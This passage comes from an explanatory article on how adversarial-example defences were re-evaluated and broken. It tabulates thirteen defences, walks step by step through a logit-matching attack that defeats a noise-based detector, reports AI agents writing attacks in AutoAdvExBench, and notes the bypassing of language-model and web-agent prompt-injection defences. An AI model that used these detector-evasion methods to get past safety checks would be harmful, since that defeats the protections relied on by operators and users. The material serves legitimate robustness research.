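| Image transformations such as patchwork reconstruction | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Stochastic activation pruning's accuracy under attack also fell to 0%. A detector by Ma and colleagues missed adversarial examples that the network classified with high confidence, even though the attack did not account for the detector. Ma and colleagues said they had not meant the detector as a defence.

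The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one a generative network can produce. Some of the images the network can produce are adversarial examples. A perfect replacement step would leave those unchanged, so in principle the defence has no robustness. The real step is imperfect and made many of them ineffective, so the attack succeeded on only 45% of MNIST images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* counts all seven defences as circumvented, which overstates this result.

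Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept only 30% at the same budget, so the encoding made adversarial training worse. Its designers had trained the model on examples from their own weak attack, so it never learned to resist stronger attacks.

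### Thirteen defences from 2020

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and lowered the measured robustness of every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not mean that every defence of the period would have failed. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the findings.

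Unless otherwise noted in the table, percentages are accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the main flaw in the original evaluation, which is a judgement because several evaluations had more than one.

| Defence | Designers' evaluation | Re-evaluation | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-WTA with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | gradient masking |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | under 0.5% | gradient masking |
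| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | gradient masking |
| Diverse ensemble, budget 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% | weak settings |
| Mixed-precision ensemble | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | weak settings |
| Detector by Hu, Yu and colleagues | 8.5% or 32% attack success at 0.1, depending on the loss | 0%, with no attacks detected | code error |
| Sparse Fourier transform, MNIST | over 75% with 55 pixels changed | median of 14.8 changed pixels to fool the model | attack ignored part of the defence |
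| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | attack ignored part of the defence |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | attack ignored part of the defence |
| Logit-noise detector | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | attack ignored part of the defence |
| Generative classifier | above 0% even at 25/255 | 0% | unsuitable loss |
| Detectors for each class | 55% | 37% | unsuitable loss |
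| Detector for speech recognition | some attacks failed with no budget | every attack succeeded | unsuitable loss |

Tramèr and colleagues broke the diverse ensemble mostly by improving the attack settings. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running 250 steps instead of 10 cut it to 10%, and three restarts to 7%. The Brendel and Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary, then made the ensemble misclassify the remaining images. The designers had reported many attacks, but three of them (BIM, PGD and PGD with momentum) were so alike that if one failed, the others probably would too. Pintor and colleagues later re-tested the ensemble at a larger budget.

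The error-correcting defence combines networks that each learn to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. Its code passed their outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and the cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. These steps were numerically unstable and ruined the gradients. The designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5. They took the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, although accuracy should have dropped to chance at that budget.

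Mixup inference blends the input with other images and averages the model's answers. The original evaluation ran several separate attacks and averaged their perturbations, but each attack was weak. When Tramèr and colleagues instead followed the gradient through the blending, accuracy fell to 43.9%, only 1.4 percentage points above the 42.5% that the same network scored without the defence.

A loss can be unsuitable even if the search maximises it perfectly. The defence with a detector for each class has a version that predicts the class with the highest detector score. The original attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could raise the true class's score just as much, leaving the prediction unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class in turn and lowered the true class's score whenever that score was the highest. Accuracy under attack fell from 55%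 to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves.

*Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of robustness research, concludes that stronger tests consistently find less robustness than first reported. This is partly inevitable, because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Researchers also have less reason to publish a re-evaluation that changes nothing. The size of the drops in 2018 and 2020 is therefore better evidence of overstated claims than their direction, since many defences lost nearly all their claimed robustness.

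### What shared libraries could have prevented

A correct library attack with enough steps might have exposed at most three of the thirteen defenses: the two ensembles with weak settings and the detector with the code error. Most of the 2018 breaks needed BPDA, which was new that year, so no library could have offered it to the designers.

The detector by Hu, Yu and colleagues is the clearest case for shared attack code. They wrote their own PGD instead of using Foolbox or CleverHans, and left out the sign function. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss can be 100,000 times smaller when a model is confident than when it is undecided, so without the sign function many steps hardly moved the image. Pintor and colleagues found the same fault when they re-tested this defence. Hu, Yu and colleagues told Tramèr and colleagues that the omission was deliberate, but the detector paper did not define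 PGD, so readers could not have known about it.

Shared code also gives researchers a strong baseline with little effort. With fixed settings, AutoAttack measured lower robust accuracy than published for 48 of 49 models. Researchers who rewrite the attacks themselves can end up with weak versions, as DeepSec's did. Shared code also makes scores easier to compare. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox for testing language models, makes the same case for that field, where attack code often contains bugs and researchers define the attacker's powers inconsistently. Maintainers can correct an error once for everyone who upgrades, as ART's did when they fixed the swapped arguments in its Auto-PGD loss.

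But a library can also spread an error to many papers. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in all four main libraries discarded successful adversarial examples found at earlier steps if the last step failed. Nobody knows how many published figures this affected. Tramèr and colleagues had avoided the problem in 2020, when their attack on the error-correcting defence kept any successful point it found.

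Libraries also make it easy to run an attack without thinking about its settings and to fill a results table with near-copies of PGD. Once a test becomes standard, designers can build a defence that passes it without being robust, and Tramèr and colleagues state an informal theorem that such a defence exists for any attack. The k-WTA defence was designed to make gradients useless, and the randomised ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues scored over 90% under AutoAttack with little real robustness.

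Checklists have the same weakness. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking, such as a one-step attack beating an iterative one, and warned that the signs might not cover every case. According to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022), other researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of them as free of masking.

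Tramèr and colleagues did not trace any of the thirteen false claims to a bug in a shared library, although they were not auditing the libraries. Most of the errors occurred because the defenses' designers chose a poor attack or ran it for too few steps. The objections to libraries therefore apply most strongly to using them as the only test. Tramèr and colleagues ran all their k-WTA experiments with Foolbox's code.

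### Why a library cannot supply an adaptive attack

The logit-noise detector by Roth and colleagues shows what an evaluator has to add to library code. It rests on the idea that random noise changes a model's answer more on an adversarial example than on an ordinary image. Let $c$ be the class that the model predicts for an input $x$, $i$ any other class, $z$ the logits and $\eta$ random noise. Leaving out a normalisation step, the detector computes

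$$T_i(x)=\big(z_c(x)-z_i(x)\big)-\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[z_c(x+\eta)-z_i(x+\eta)\big]$$

The first bracket is the predicted class's lead over class $i$, and the second is its average lead after adding noise. $T_i$ measures how much the lead shrinks, and the detector rejects the input if $T_i$ exceeds a set threshold for any class.

Suppose the threshold is 3. These invented numbers show how four kinds of image would fare.

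| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage | Detector's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 8 | 7 | 1 | accept |
| Adversarial example from PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | reject |
| Adversarial example from C&W | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | reject |
| Adversarial example with an ordinary image's logits | 8 | 6 | 2 | accept |

PGD keeps optimizing after the model has changed its answer, which gives the wrong answer an abnormally large lead. C&W stops just past the decision boundary, where noise easily pushes the image back across it. Roth and colleagues had also tried PGD with gradients averaged over the noise. This makes the wrong answer more stable, but its lead is still far above normal, so the detector caught most of these images too.

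Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack needed an example with an ordinary lead and ordinary resistance to noise. They built it as follows.

1. Choose an unaltered image $x_t$ from a different class and record its logits.
2. Use PGD to change the original image, within the budget of 8/255, so that its logits come as close as possible to the recorded ones. The attack minimises $\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$.
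3. Average the gradient of this loss over random noise, so that the match also holds when the detector adds noise.

Steps 1 and 2 alone fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. After step 3 was added, it caught none, although it rejects some ordinary images by mistake.

Every component of this attack already existed. CleverHans included feature adversaries, which work in much the same way. But someone had to work out from the detector's formula that matching logits would defeat it. The same attack would probably fail if the detector used an adversarially trained network, whose logits are much harder to match. Tramèr and colleagues therefore warn against reusing their attacks as templates. They also argue that no automated tool can test every defence thoroughly. AutoAttack had been run on four of the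 thirteen defences they studied, and it only partly succeeded on two that their own attacks defeated completely. It can't be applied directly to detectors.

### AI agents that write attacks

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent was a language model that could read files and write and run code. The agent received a defence's source code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return adversarial examples. An attack succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

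The benchmark has 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Carlini and colleagues could reproduce only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code. Most of the others failed because of outdated libraries or missing documentation, and the team stresses that this does not make those papers wrong.

The best agent on the published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Working in stages, it got 31 defences to run as a function from images to scores, computed gradients for 22, and ran working FGSM attacks on 13 and working PGD attacks on 11. Half of its 40 failures therefore came before it had a model to attack. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix. In one case it replaced a difficult step's gradient with one that summed the pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction.

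Defences with simplified code were easier to break. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defences but far fewer published ones (the paper gives both 6 and 9). No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

These models date from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so 21% is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Newer models may also have seen published attacks on some of these defences in their training data, although giving the early-2025 agents the attack paper did not help them much.

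As with any attack, an agent's success is easy to check, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. *Claudini* (2026), which used an AI agent to write new attack algorithms against language models, argues that agent-written attacks should become the minimum test for a defence.

### Are robustness problems getting harder to evaluate?

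The case for shared attack code depends on everyone defining the problem in the same way. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this agreement is disappearing as research moves from image classifiers to language models. With images, researchers can agree on a perturbation budget, a loss and a test for errors, yet many published evaluations were still unsound. With language models, the goal is often to prevent "harmful" output, which has no formal definition. Attackers can usually write any text they like, so there is no equivalent of the 8/255 limit used for images. Because text is discrete, gradients are also a poor guide to the next change.

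Scoring is also harder because evaluators often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge can make mistakes or be attacked itself. Companies also update their models without notice, so a later researcher may not be able to test the same system and reproduce the result, even with a perfect record of the attack's settings.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that simple algorithms beat people at attacking image defences, while human experts still beat automated attacks on language models. Re-evaluations have also broken language-model defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study that bypassed 12 defences and another that bypassed all eight it tested.

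Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that the new problems look harder only because the field has moved from simplified exercises to real security. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved. They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness study narrow, well-defined problems like the norm-bounded setting for images, although a decade of work has not solved that one either.
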